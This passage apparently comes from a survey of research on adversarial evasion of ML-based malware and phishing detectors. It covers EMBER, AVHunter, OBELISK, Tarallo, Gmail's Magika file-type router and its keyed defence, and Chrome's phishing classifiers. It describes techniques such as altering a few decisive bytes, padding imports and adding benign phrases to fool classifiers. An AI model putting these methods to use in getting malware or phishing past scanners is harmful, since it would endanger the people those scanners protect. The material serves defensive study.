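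Attacks of this kind have usually done much better against laboratory models than against products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) summarises results reported by the developers of several attacks. The laboratory target was usually EMBER, a set of decision trees trained on a public dataset of Windows programs.

| Attack | Evasion rate, laboratory models | Evasion rate, commercial products |
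|---|---|---|
| AMG | 53.84% (EMBER) | 2.31% on average (VirusTotal) |
| MAB-Malware | 74–97% (several models) | 32–48% (VirusTotal) |
| GAMMA, as tested by the makers of MalwareTotal | 74.26% (EMBER) | 17.33% and 14.93% (two products) |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% (EMBER) | 92.63% and 98.52% (the same two products) |

MalwareTotal is an important exception because it succeeded against layered products. It also had the widest choice of changes, including rearranging the program's code.

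AMG learns by trial and error which changes fool EMBER, but a version that chose its changes at random evaded the commercial products more often, 11.65% of the time. Random changes also worked better in one test of an older attack, Gym-malware. They reduced the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file from 54 to 16, while the trained version reduced it to 26. Training against a laboratory model apparently helped little against products, though the changes themselves had some effect.

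### Added imports in the laboratory and on VirusTotal

*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, May 2026) shows how fragile a detector can be when it relies on one type of evidence. Windows programs list the operating-system functions they may call, such as those for opening a file or connecting to a network. These are called *imports*, and a program can list functions that it never calls. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues trained a detector on imports alone, using 3,799 programs in six categories. One category was malware, and the other five were harmless software, such as office programs and security tools.

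The attacker in this study knew which features the detector used and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's internal weights. A neural network chose which imports to add to each malicious program so that the program would resemble the harmless category it was already closest to. The network could not remove imports. The detector caught 87.5% of the malware before the attack, 75% with five added imports, 30% with 20 and 5% with 50.

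The effect depended mostly on which imports were added. Adding the 20 most common imports of the same harmless category lowered detection only to 69%, and adding 20 at random had almost no effect. Of the programs that evaded the detector after 20 well-chosen additions, 99% ended up in the intended category.

The drop to 30% is an average over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and each run tested only about 100 malicious programs. The detector was also weaker than a product would have to be. It classified 85.3% of programs correctly, and it chose the most likely category instead of keeping false positives below a fixed limit. The researchers tested changes to lists of features rather than to real programs.

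In a test on real files, Dautartas and colleagues added 50 imports to each of ten malicious programs and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged a program fell from 48.7 to 22.3. The reduction ranged from 31% to 75%, and 12 engines still flagged the most successful altered file.

It is unclear how much of this drop came from the imports. To add them, the researchers had to rebuild the import table and insert two new sections, which changed the file in many other ways. They did not submit a version with 50 random imports for comparison. A control like the Android apps that Scano and colleagues re-signed but otherwise left unaltered would have helped separate the effects.

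### Which bytes the products react to

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a malicious file commercial antivirus products depend on to detect it. They used their system, AVHunter, to test 11 products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, Avast, McAfee and the open-source scanner ClamAV. The products returned only *hard labels*, which are verdicts without scores. The researchers had no limit on submissions and needed about 67 per malicious file.

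On average across the products, detection of 93.26% of the malicious files depended on fewer than 20 bytes per file, and altering those bytes was enough to make the product miss the file. Files in this study could be up to a megabyte long.

Yang and colleagues then trained a surrogate model for each product that predicted the product's verdict and, unlike an ordinary surrogate, the regions of the file on which that verdict depended. The surrogates agreed with the products on 97.43% of test files. The regions they marked covered 85.07% of the decisive positions while taking up about 0.05% of the bytes. About a third of the marked regions contained no position the researchers had confirmed as decisive.

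To check these predictions, the researchers encrypted the marked regions of malicious programs and added code that restored them when the program ran. They compared this method with GAMMA and with MalGuise, an attack that alters the program's control flow.

| Attack | Average evasion rate | Average size of the change, relative to the file |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 9.43% | 345.37% |
| MalGuise | 20.87% | 11.31% |
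| Changing the regions that AVHunter marked | 83.78% | 3.22% |

The evasion rate for the targeted attack was lowest on ClamAV, at 75.01%, and highest on Dr.Web, at 92.47%. In a separate check on 48 programs, 91.67% still worked after the targeted attack modified them, the same share as for GAMMA.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GAMMA because Yang and colleagues ran its search against their surrogates instead of the products, and had trained those surrogates on files with added harmless sections. But the MalwareTotal paper had also reported low rates of 15% to 17% for GAMMA on commercial products.

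### A signature or a learned boundary?

These results suggest that such attacks may often be evading signatures rather than a boundary that a model has learned. A signature matches whenever its pattern is present, however much harmless content surrounds it, which would explain why GAMMA enlarged the files so much and achieved so little. Changing a few bytes of the pattern breaks the match, even if the rest of the file still looks like malware.

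Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, copying marked regions from malware into harmless programs. This triggered false alarms in nine of the 11 products, on average for 81.33% of the programs. Most of the copied regions were very small compared with the files. Signatures are designed to detect malware from such small regions, whereas a model that analyzes the whole file would be less likely to change its classification because of them.

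The most direct evidence comes from ClamAV, whose signatures are public. The researchers located the matching signatures in 96.64% of the samples, and in 97.39% of those, the signatures overlapped with the positions AVHunter had found. However, ClamAV is only one of the 11 products and relies heavily on signatures, while the rules of the ten commercial products are secret. A learned model's verdict could also depend on a few bytes, for instance if they are in an important header field or the file's score is close to the threshold.

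Yang and colleagues concentrated on malware with fewer than 20 decisive positions, which they acknowledge may favour simple detection rules. Learned models may have been responsible for more of the remaining 7%. The study tested only static scanning. A product that monitors the program as it runs could still recognise the malicious code once it has been restored.

This affects how to read the drops in VirusTotal detections that many studies report. An attack designed to fool a learned model may succeed against a product because it happened to break a signature, and the random changes that did so well for AMG and Gym-malware may have worked the same way. Malware writers altered files to avoid signatures long before antivirus software used machine learning. The usual remedy is to add a new signature, which takes less work than retraining a model but has to be repeated for every new variant.

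The decisive regions changed slowly. When Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after seven months of updates, the average evasion rate of the altered files had fallen by only 7.26 percentage points. The largest drop was 16.08 points, on Windows Defender. The researchers kept their experiments in isolated environments, so the results do not show how quickly vendors would react to altered malware in circulation. The paper's suggested defences, such as more frequent updates and random switching between sets of patterns, are still untested.

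### OBELISK, a system whose layers researchers can inspect

Because products do not show which layer made a decision, Ponte and colleagues built their own three-layer system, OBELISK. For the first layer, they collected public signatures and discarded every rule that flagged a harmless program in the training data, which left 236 rules. An allowlist held the fingerprints of 2,648 Windows system files. The second layer was a set of decision trees using the same kinds of features as EMBER. The third was Nebula, a neural network whose input is a report of what a program did in an emulator. The training data contained 71,505 malicious and 28,707 harmless programs.

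In the standard version, the static model can end the check only by flagging a file. Everything else goes to the emulator, including almost all harmless software, and the average check takes at least four seconds. The faster versions also let the static model clear files. If p is the probability it assigns to a file being malware, a number δ determines what happens next:

- If p ≤ δ, the system accepts the file as harmless.
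- If p ≥ 1 − δ, it flags the file as malware.
- If p lies in between, it sends the file to the emulator.

A larger δ saves time because fewer files go through the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tested 12 values, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in three versions of the system. The first version trained both models on all the available data. The second trained the static model only on files that the signature layer had not settled. The third also trained the dynamic model only on files about which the static model was unsure. With the standard version, this made 37 configurations, all set to a false positive rate of about 1%.

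The third version with the largest δ was the fastest system to train. Its dynamic model learned from 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. It still detected about 96% of unaltered malware, so on an ordinary accuracy test the faster training would seem to have almost no drawback.

#### Four attackers

The researchers attacked the system with 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers. They used padding of up to 1.5 KB and GAMMA with sections from harmless programs. The threat models differed only in what the attacker knew. The last column of the table shows how many attacks the standard system's signature layer stopped.

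| Threat model | What the attacker knows | What the attack is prepared on | Stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the system's components | A public surrogate model | About 75% |
| 2 | The signatures | The signatures and the surrogate | About 25% |
| 3 | The static model, but not its thresholds | The real static model | About 75% |
| 4 | The signatures and the static model | Both real components | About 25% |

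The third attacker resembles Skylight Cyber, which had extracted the static model from a product. This attacker could plausibly know the signatures too, because many products store them on the user's computer.

As the attacker's knowledge increased from the first threat model to the fourth, attacks that fooled the components they were prepared on became more likely to get through the whole system. Knowing the static model did not help the attacker get past the signatures, which still stopped about three quarters of the attacks. Most of that protection disappeared once the attacker knew the signatures.

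Some of the uninformed attackers' attempts failed because the sections they added from harmless programs contained a pattern that triggered a rule. An attacker who knew the rules could leave those sections out. Neither padding nor GAMMA removes a pattern that is already in the malware, which may be why the signatures still stopped about a quarter of the attacks. The signatures had detected a similar share of the unaltered malware in OBELISK's ordinary tests.

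#### How saving time helps the attacker

Suppose an attacker adds harmless content to a malicious program until the static model's p falls from 0.99 to 0.02. If δ is 0.003, the program still goes to the emulator, where the dynamic model may detect it. If δ is 0.037, the system accepts the program without running it, so the attacker gets past all three layers by fooling only the static model, provided that no signature matched.

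The standard version has no such shortcut, and it was the most robust configuration under almost every threat model, though some of the others matched it under the third. The versions trained on filtered data were weaker partly because their models had fewer training examples. In the system that was fastest to train, the dynamic model stopped almost none of the attacks that had passed the first two layers.

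However, the filtered versions were most robust at intermediate values of δ, around 0.003 to 0.005, rather than at the smallest. A very small δ sends many more files to the dynamic model, which is the less accurate of the two. Even unaltered malware was more likely to go undetected at low values. With an intermediate δ, the third version detected fewer attacks than the standard system, by less than 10% on average. Ponte and colleagues recommend this version as a compromise when no single constraint dominates, and the standard system when a delay of several seconds is acceptable.

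Attacks that failed also slowed the system down. A program with added content takes longer to analyse, and one that gets past the first two layers has to run in the emulator. An attacker might exploit this to overload a scanner, though the researchers have not yet tested this.

OBELISK probably looks more robust than it would be against a determined attacker. Ponte and colleagues prepared every attack on its first layers or on a surrogate, because waiting for the emulator after each attempt would have taken too long. An attacker who adapted to the whole system should do at least as well. The signatures may also have had an advantage, since the researchers collected them in 2025 and most of the malware dated from 2022, which gave analysts three years to write rules for it.

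### Changing what a program appears to do

None of OBELISK's four attackers tried to deceive the dynamic model directly. Ponte and colleagues found no well-maintained tool for doing so. They ruled out Tarallo, for example, which depends on Cuckoo, a test environment whose development ended in 2021.

Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (*Tarallo*, 2024) attacked neural networks that classify a program by the sequence of requests it makes to Windows. The attacker may add requests but not remove any, because the malware needs the original ones. Tarallo calculates where an extra request would most affect the detector's classification and modifies the program to make that request when it runs. When the researchers changed only the recorded sequences, they needed to add about 27 requests on average to evade detection, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

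A real program can behave differently each time it runs. Malware may contact a server in one run, then fail to connect in the next and make quite different requests. An addition that disguises the first sequence of requests may end up in the wrong place in the second. Tarallo therefore records each program five times. One strategy disguises the longest recording, and the other searches for additions that work on all five at once.

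The paper's headline success rate of 99% (72 of 73 runs) comes from the most favourable case, in which the attacker knew the detector and few kinds of request were available. With no limit on the kinds of request and up to 20% more requests in total, the longest-recording strategy evaded detection in 57% of runs and the combined strategy in 75%. These are percentages of program runs, not of malware samples, so the same altered program could evade detection in one run and be caught in the next.

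When Digregorio and colleagues tested the attack on a different detector, unknown to the attacker, its success rate was between 47% and 63%. They had planned to run this detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but at that setting it could not reliably recognise even the unaltered malware. They therefore accepted false positive rates of 10% to 32.5%, which are far too high for a product. The results show that the attack can transfer, but not how well it would work against a behavioural detector that is fit for use.

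The altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound, because some apparent failures may have been ordinary variation between runs. But the test was also lenient, and a program that usually failed could have passed it. It checked only for requests that the original had made in every recorded run, and the altered program passed if it made each of them in at least one of its own runs.

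### What hardening gains and costs

Adversarial training is the most common way to harden a static model, but in the PDFrate experiments it helped only against attacks that the defender anticipated. Retraining also carries risks if attackers can tamper with the malware samples that developers collect.

*PhantomCall* (2026) tests an attack on Windows detectors that changes a program's function call graph. The attack adds small functions and calls to them. These functions run but do nothing of consequence. On malware collected in 2025, the best version of the attack evaded three detectors 85% to 100% of the time. In sandbox tests, 86% to 97% of the evasive programs kept their malicious behaviour.

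After further training on altered malware, the detectors still missed between 26% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model. This was a considerable improvement for the best detector.

A second defence used rules that looked for structural traces of the added functions. These rules caught every altered program, but they also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 harmless programs, that means 950 to 1,740 false alarms, compared with 10 or 100 at the settings used for the detectors themselves. Attackers could also weaken the rule that had caused the fewest false alarms by making the added functions call one another.

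## Gmail's file-type model: a small error that misdirects the scanner

OBELISK sends every file it cannot yet classify to the same next layer. Gmail has different scanners for different kinds of file, so it must first identify an attachment's type. Magika, a small neural network that does not look for malware, does part of that job. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that changing a few bytes of a file could make Magika misidentify its type, and they used such changes to help get a malicious PDF through Gmail. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several of them had built Magika.

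### What Magika decides

Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a talk by Bursztein, one of Magika's developers. Several scanners examine the attachments, a decision engine combines their verdicts, and Gmail runs some files in isolation as an additional check. Some scanners are specialised, such as one for Office documents that analyses their macros, the small programs a document can contain. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) explains that specialised scanners need too much computing power to run on every file.

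The file name is a poor guide to the type because the sender can change it. Older tools search the content for hand-written patterns, such as the characters that normally open a PDF, but these patterns break easily. In one example from Fratantonio and colleagues, a standard tool recognised a line of JavaScript only when it had no spaces around the equals sign.

Magika was trained on 24 million files of 113 types. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and assigns a probability to every type. If no type's probability reaches the threshold set for that type, Magika returns only "text" or "unknown". On 1.2 million test files, its average F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed identifications, was 99%. It takes about 6 milliseconds per file, regardless of the file's size.

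Google's release announcement, *Magika* (2024), reports that the model sent 11% more files to the specialised document scanners and reduced unidentified files to 3%. The model also helps Gmail enforce its ban on executable attachments when a sender disguises one as another file type.

### Why the router is the easier target

To get a malicious Office document past the document scanner, an attacker has to hide the macros from software designed to find them, without breaking the macros. An attacker who targets Magika, the model that chooses the scanner, only has to make the 1,536 bytes it reads look less like an Office document. The macros can stay as they are, and Magika may never read the part of the file that contains them.

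According to Bursztein's figures for 2021, Gmail's AI document scanner alone caught 36% of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected, other scanners alone caught 12%, and both caught the rest. If none of these documents had reached the AI scanner and the others had worked as usual, about 36% would have got through. Misrouting could let more through if the other scanners also depend on the file type, or fewer if Gmail sends doubtful files to several scanners. Nasr and colleagues give no comparable figure for the system they attacked.

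Attackers could exploit this step long before it involved machine learning. In 2012 Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* called file processing "the weakest link of malware defense" and described 45 ways to make a scanner misjudge a file's type or internal structure while the recipient's computer still opened it correctly. All 36 antivirus scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of these tricks. The researchers used simple viruses whose exact code was already in the scanners' databases, and left that code unchanged. Three of the tricks also worked on Gmail's scanner, though the researchers knew nothing about it.

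Criminals use a related trick, the *polyglot*, a file that is valid in two formats at once. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Koch, Dixon and colleagues searched public reports on attacks for *Where the Polyglots Are* (2024) and found 15 attacks that had used polyglots, including one linked to the North Korean group Lazarus. They also cite a test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 files that combined a JPEG picture with a malicious Java program. They suspect that the products identified the files as pictures and never examined the program. Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) reports that polyglots have become more common in attacks in recent years. Magika gives one type per file, so its normal output cannot show that a file has two formats.

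Other routers have the same weakness. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked software that saves money by sending easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive model. They found that adding certain short sequences of text to any question made the router send it to the expensive model.

### What the attacker knows

Nasr and colleagues' first threat model is white-box. For most products this assumes more access than an attacker would have, but it was realistic for Gmail. Google had published Magika's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine a model's answers, and Gmail was using the same ones. The researchers guessed this and then sent several files through Gmail, which behaved as the public model predicted. Skylight Cyber, by contrast, had to take apart Cylance's software to get at its model.

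The second threat model, which the researchers call black-box, lets the defender keep a few secrets, such as a private model's weights or a key. The attacker still knows the published design and training code, and can collect similar data and train surrogate models. The researchers tested defences in this setting.

In both cases the attacker alters finished malware. Nasr and colleagues consider this realistic because writing malware and fooling a neural network take different skills. They also assume that the attacker can avoid signatures by using malware not used in an earlier campaign.

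### Five bytes without constraints, thirteen with them

The first experiment did not require the altered files to still open. It used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised at the time, and an attack counted as successful if Magika misidentified the file's type.

The researchers adapted a search method that others had developed to attack language models. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't follow the gradient in tiny steps. Instead, the search uses the gradient to find positions where a change is likely to matter most, tries replacements there, keeps the one that does the most damage to the model's answer, and repeats. The researchers aimed to change as few bytes as possible, so they measured the size of a change by its ℓ0 norm, the number of bytes altered.

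Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so the attack changes about 0.3% of the model's input, which Nasr and colleagues consider normal for attacks of this kind. As a share of the whole file, the change can be much smaller: in a five-megabyte file, it is one byte in a million.

Many of these altered files would have been useless to an attacker. A PDF may no longer open if its first characters are changed, and other formats contain lengths or checksums that must be correct. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore changed only bytes that do not affect how a file works, such as those in comments. They found that most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file.

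The researchers tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. With up to 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on every format, and with no limit it always succeeded. Office files needed the most changes. The eight-byte increase over the earlier figure can't be attributed solely to keeping files intact, because the earlier figure covers 113 file types and this one only seven. According to the paper, all its experiments used the same 1,130 files, which would leave only ten for each format.

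Both percentages measure how often Magika confuses file types, not how often malware gets through Gmail. The files came from Magika's own test data, and when Fratantonio and colleagues collected that data, they left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones for which Nasr and colleagues confirmed that malware still worked after the changes. For the other formats, they assumed that files would still work because of how the attack was designed, as Pierazzi and colleagues did with their Android apps. The assumption is safer here because text in a comment is less likely to disrupt a program than a transplanted block of code.

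### One PDF sent through Gmail

With permission from the Gmail team, the researchers then tested the whole detection pipeline. They chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that signatures would not stop it. They altered it to fool Magika and made further changes to fool traditional file-type tools.

They also had to remove the ".pdf" from the file name, because Gmail appeared to send any malicious file with that extension to its PDF scanner without relying on Magika. Gmail also blocked files ending in ".exe" when someone tried to attach them. It delivered the altered PDF to a second account belonging to the researchers.

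The file still opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, because Ubuntu looks at a file's content when the extension is missing. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to add the extension, and some people would hesitate to open such a file.

The demonstration shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work, because it involved a single document that many scanners already missed. Nasr and colleagues also report no test in which Gmail blocked the same PDF with only its extension removed. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the misrouting contributed, or whether the PDF scanner would have caught the file.

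### Defences that an attacker can imitate

The obvious remedy was for Gmail to stop using the public weights. The researchers tried several ways of making a private model different from the public one, and for each they tested how well an attacker could do with surrogate models.

The simplest way to build a surrogate is to train the same design again from a different random starting point. Attacks prepared on one such model fooled another only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But the attacker can train more surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them, since these are more likely to exploit something that all models of this kind share. With enough surrogates, the attack succeeded almost as often as one prepared on the target itself. Changing the number and size of the model's layers made attacks harder to transfer, but larger and more varied collections of surrogates again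 helped the attacker.

Another option was to hide which bytes the model reads. The private model still took 1,536 bytes, but from positions shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. This made attacks from a single surrogate considerably less successful. An attacker who trained surrogates with up to 4,096 different shifts could still succeed more than 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce the computing power required by sending test files to the target and using its answers to narrow down the likely positions.

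Adversarial training had a more direct drawback. The researchers trained the private model on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes, labelled with their true types. This protected it against changes up to the size used in training, but larger ones soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with 10 bytes and below 90% with 15. In a million files, errors would rise from 10,000 to 30,000 and then to more than 100,000. Real traffic contains a different mix of types from the test data, so the actual numbers would differ, but even the smaller drop would be noticeable in a mail service of Gmail's size.

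The researchers took a further defence from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. That study concerned companies that keep a large model on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. Attacks transfer between two models more easily when their gradients point in similar directions, so Hong and colleagues retrain the published model to make its gradients different. In the version for Magika, training minimises:

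error of the public model + λ · similarity of the two models' gradients

The first term keeps the public model accurate, and λ sets the weight of the second. This defence, called *similarity unpairing*, hardly affected the public model's accuracy and made attacks from that model less successful. But an attacker who knew about it could train more models in the same way and use them together, which greatly reduced the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate. Changing the published model also does nothing about copies of an earlier release that people have already downloaded.

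### A secret key in front of the model

All these defences leave the attacker with a manageable number of possibilities to try. Gmail instead adopted a defence that uses a secret key. It borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. AES works in repeated rounds that substitute bytes, rearrange them, mix them and combine them with the key.

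The private model passes its 1,536 bytes through a single round of encryption, as 96 separate blocks, and learns to recognise file types from the scrambled result. Full encryption would leave nothing for the model to recognise. After one round, identical blocks still produce identical output under the same key, so the typical opening of a PDF becomes a different but consistent pattern. Cryptographers usually avoid encrypting blocks separately because it preserves such repetitions, but a classifier needs them. The researchers also tried linking each block to the one before it, but this reduced accuracy too much.

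Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate with their own key and finds that changing one byte makes the surrogate classify a PDF as a ZIP file. Under that key, the change produces a scrambled block that the surrogate associates with ZIP files. Under Gmail's key, the same change produces a different block, which Gmail's model may not associate with any particular file type. The attacker can't realistically train a surrogate for every key, because even the shortest AES key has 128 bits.

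Nasr and colleagues tested this defense against an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes by the model, since large numbers of random changes could fool it too. One round took less than a microsecond per file and did not greatly reduce accuracy, but additional rounds reduced it sharply.

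Researchers had already tried secret keys as a defence for image classifiers. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, started from the cryptographic principle that a defence should hold even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to change each block of a picture. In the tests in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), attackers tried 100,000 random keys and trained surrogate models with the ten most promising, but had limited success.

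The Gmail study applied the idea to a production system, where the task may suit it unusually well. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the defence works because file types differ so strongly that their patterns survive the scrambling. A model that separates malicious documents from harmless ones relies on subtler differences and might lose too much accuracy with the same defence.

An attacker who obtained both the key and the weights could still attack the model directly, and one who could submit enough files might succeed by trial and error. Attacks prepared on completely unrelated models might also work against it. The researchers wanted to ensure that someone with the public version gained no advantage from it. Hong and colleagues had set a similar goal, which they considered much more achievable than making a model robust to every attack.

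Nasr and colleagues worked with Google engineers to install the one-round version in Gmail. They report that none of their attacks works there any more. They published the code for the defence but not for the attacks.

### Were gradients the practical choice?

Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker targeting Gmail should use gradients. They present this case as an exception to an objection critics often raise against this research, that real attackers do not compute gradients because they have easier methods. Writing malware that a good scanner cannot recognise is laborious, whereas Magika's weights were public and methods for attacking neural networks already existed.

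Their results support this for Magika itself. But they give no success rate for an attacker without gradients against the original model, although an appendix describes one who makes random changes and keeps the best. Their demonstration also needed changes that did not involve gradients, such as removing the file extension and misleading the traditional file-type tools.

Other attacks could also get past Gmail's scanners at about the same time. *Inbox Invasion*, a 2025 Black Hat Asia presentation, describes attacks that exploit differences in how mail services and mail programs interpret a message's structure, so that a scanner may miss an attachment that the recipient's program displays. It reports 19 new methods, which affected all the services tested, including Gmail, and Google acknowledged the presenters' report. None of these methods depended on fooling a neural network, so although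 gradients were a convenient way to get past Magika, they were probably not the easiest way to get past Gmail.

The researchers had doubts about measuring attacks by the number of bytes changed. As with other malware, a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as dangerous as one with ten if it still works. They kept the measure because it shows how fragile a model is and lets them compare defences.

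The figure of 50 bytes for a 20% success rate therefore doesn't show how difficult an attack would be. Most of the formats the researchers examined have room for over 1,000 harmless changes, so an attacker has ample room to change 50 bytes. A 20% success rate could also be enough for someone with several pieces of malware. If each of five files had an independent 20% chance of fooling Magika, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The defence makes the router much harder to fool than before, when changing five bytes was usually enough. The researchers' stated goal was to make it harder to fool than the scanners behind it, but checking that would require testing those scanners too.

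### What publishing the model changed

Google released Magika in February 2024 to help other developers and researchers identify files more accurately. In a later paper on the model, Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might use the open model to find changes that would fool it. Using the same weights in Gmail was the mistake that made the white-box attack possible.

Publishing a model that is only similar to the private one also carries a risk. Hong and colleagues studied 19 pairs of image classifiers, each with a large private model and a smaller published version. Attackers who had the smaller version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. But defending only against attackers who rely on public models is easier than defending against those who have the real one. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence designed for that narrower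 purpose. On a standard set of images, the defended model was right 62% of the time under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best model with ordinary adversarial training. On unaltered images, it was only two percentage points less accurate than an undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues argue that openness also helped the defenders, because it let researchers study a real system and improve it. Their study only partly supports this, because they had Gmail's permission, test data from Magika's developers and engineers who could install the fix. An outside team might have had none of these.

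Magika is still open source. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and support for over 200 file types. VirusTotal and abuse.ch, a project that collects information on malware, both use it, according to Google's project page (*Magika*). Nasr and colleagues did not test version 1.0, but anyone who relies on published weights to sort untrusted files gives attackers the same white-box access that they had to Gmail's model. Other organisations could train a private version with their own key, but they would have to collect their own training data because Google's is not public. Training the first version took almost seven days on a single graphics card.

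## Chrome's phishing page classifier: a model that ships to every user

Google's Chrome browser includes a detector for phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites, usually their login pages, to steal passwords. The detector runs on the user's own computer, so everyone who installs Chrome gets a copy, including the people who make phishing pages. Google could replace Gmail's public file-type model with a private one because Gmail runs on the company's own servers, but it can't do the same with Chrome's detector.

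### Why the detector is in the browser

The simplest protection is a blocklist of known phishing addresses, but adding new pages takes time. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 75% of victims reached the page before a blocklist covered it. A detector in the browser can classify a page that nobody has reported yet. It also examines the same page the user gets, whereas some phishing sites show a harmless page to the automated visitors that security companies send.

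The drawback of running the classifier in the browser is that an attacker can read its code, watch it work and copy the model out of memory, as Liang, Su and colleagues pointed out in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* in 2016. If the classifier ran on a server, an attacker could only submit pages and study the answers. With a copy of the model, the attacker can test any number of pages without Google noticing, and a page that fools the copy should fool every browser with the same model. A secret key like Gmail's would not help much, because Chrome would have to store it on the same computer as the model.

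### The 2016 study: hidden words that attackers could guess

The filter that Liang and colleagues studied protected over a billion Chrome users. It used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence. It had 2,130 scoring rules, and all but the first, a fixed starting value, referred to between one and four features of a page, such as a phrase in its text, a part of its address or an element of its code. The filter calculated:

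log odds = w₁ + Σ wᵢ · (product of the feature values in rule i)

score = e^(log odds) / (1 + e^(log odds))

Each w is a weight, positive if the rule indicates phishing and negative if it indicates a legitimate page. A feature counts as 0 if it is absent, so a rule has an effect only when all its features are present. Chrome sent the address to Google's servers for a final decision only if the score was 0.5 or higher, and otherwise treated the page as legitimate.

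Google tried to keep the features secret by storing only their *hashes*. A hash function turns text into a code from which nobody can feasibly calculate the original. But anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match, and a phishing filter is likely to look for only a limited number of words and web addresses. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features by guessing in bulk, which gave them 84.8% of the rules in full and a further 9.2% in part. Text collections in seven languages were enough to recover about two thirds of the hidden phrases in under nine hours.

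They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features typical of legitimate pages or by removing features typical of phishing. Either method got all 100 past the filter. When they added only features of the page's code, they needed 2.2 per page on average and never more than six. Removing features was harder, because a page has a limited number to remove and some also appear in rules that count in the page's favour, but five removals were always enough.

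A page imitating Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986, and adding six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784. In log odds, the score fell from 6.57 to −0.95, an average of about 1.25 per phrase. Because the model only adds up evidence, a few phrases that counted strongly against phishing could outweigh the evidence for it, even when the original score was close to 1.

Google's developers had considered such attacks on a related classifier that ran on their servers. They expected that an attacker could not evade it while keeping a phishing page usable and similar to the original. Liang and colleagues disagreed in the case of the browser's filter, because an attacker who knows its rules can choose additions that visitors never see.

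Liang and colleagues found no complete remedy. Google could choose longer phrases, which are harder to guess at random, but an attacker can still take candidates from real web pages. Closing the source code or scrambling the program would slow the analysis, but the classifier still has to run on a machine the attacker controls. They therefore called protecting such classifiers an open problem.

### A screenshot of 48 by 48 pixels

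Google later added a classifier that judges a page by its appearance, which hidden text does not change. In 2023 Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, tested this newer version of Chrome's detector. It had three stages:

- *URL blacklist*: before loading a page, Chrome checks its address against a list of known phishing addresses.
- *Logistic regression*: once the page has loaded, Chrome scores its address, code and words, much as it did in 2016.
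- *Image classifier*: Chrome takes a screenshot of the page and passes it to a neural network.

A page has to get through all three stages. The 2016 method still worked on the second, so Miao and colleagues concentrated on the third.

Chrome first shrinks the screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels, then enlarges it to 224 by 224, the network's input size, which does not restore the lost detail. For a 1920 by 1080 screen, each pixel in the shrunken picture covers about 900 of the original pixels. Text is illegible at that size, so the network has to classify the page mostly by its colours and rough layout.

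The network has 19 outputs, one for harmless pages and 18 for kinds of phishing. Each of the 18 has its own threshold, and exceeding any one of them marks the page as suspicious. Google hashed the output names, but Miao and colleagues inferred from the network's scores for known phishing pages that the 18 phishing outputs probably stand for frequently imitated companies such as Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Netflix.

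### A model without gradients

Miao and colleagues extracted the network from a running copy of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. They wanted to use a gradient attack, but Chrome's copy of the network is in a compressed format meant for phones and other small devices. Software for this format calculates the network's output but not the slopes that a gradient attack needs.

The compression also rounds the numbers inside the network. An ordinary network calculates with 32-bit decimal numbers, while this one uses whole numbers from 0 to 255, which makes the file 75% smaller. A whole number Q stands for the real value

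R = S · (Q − Z)

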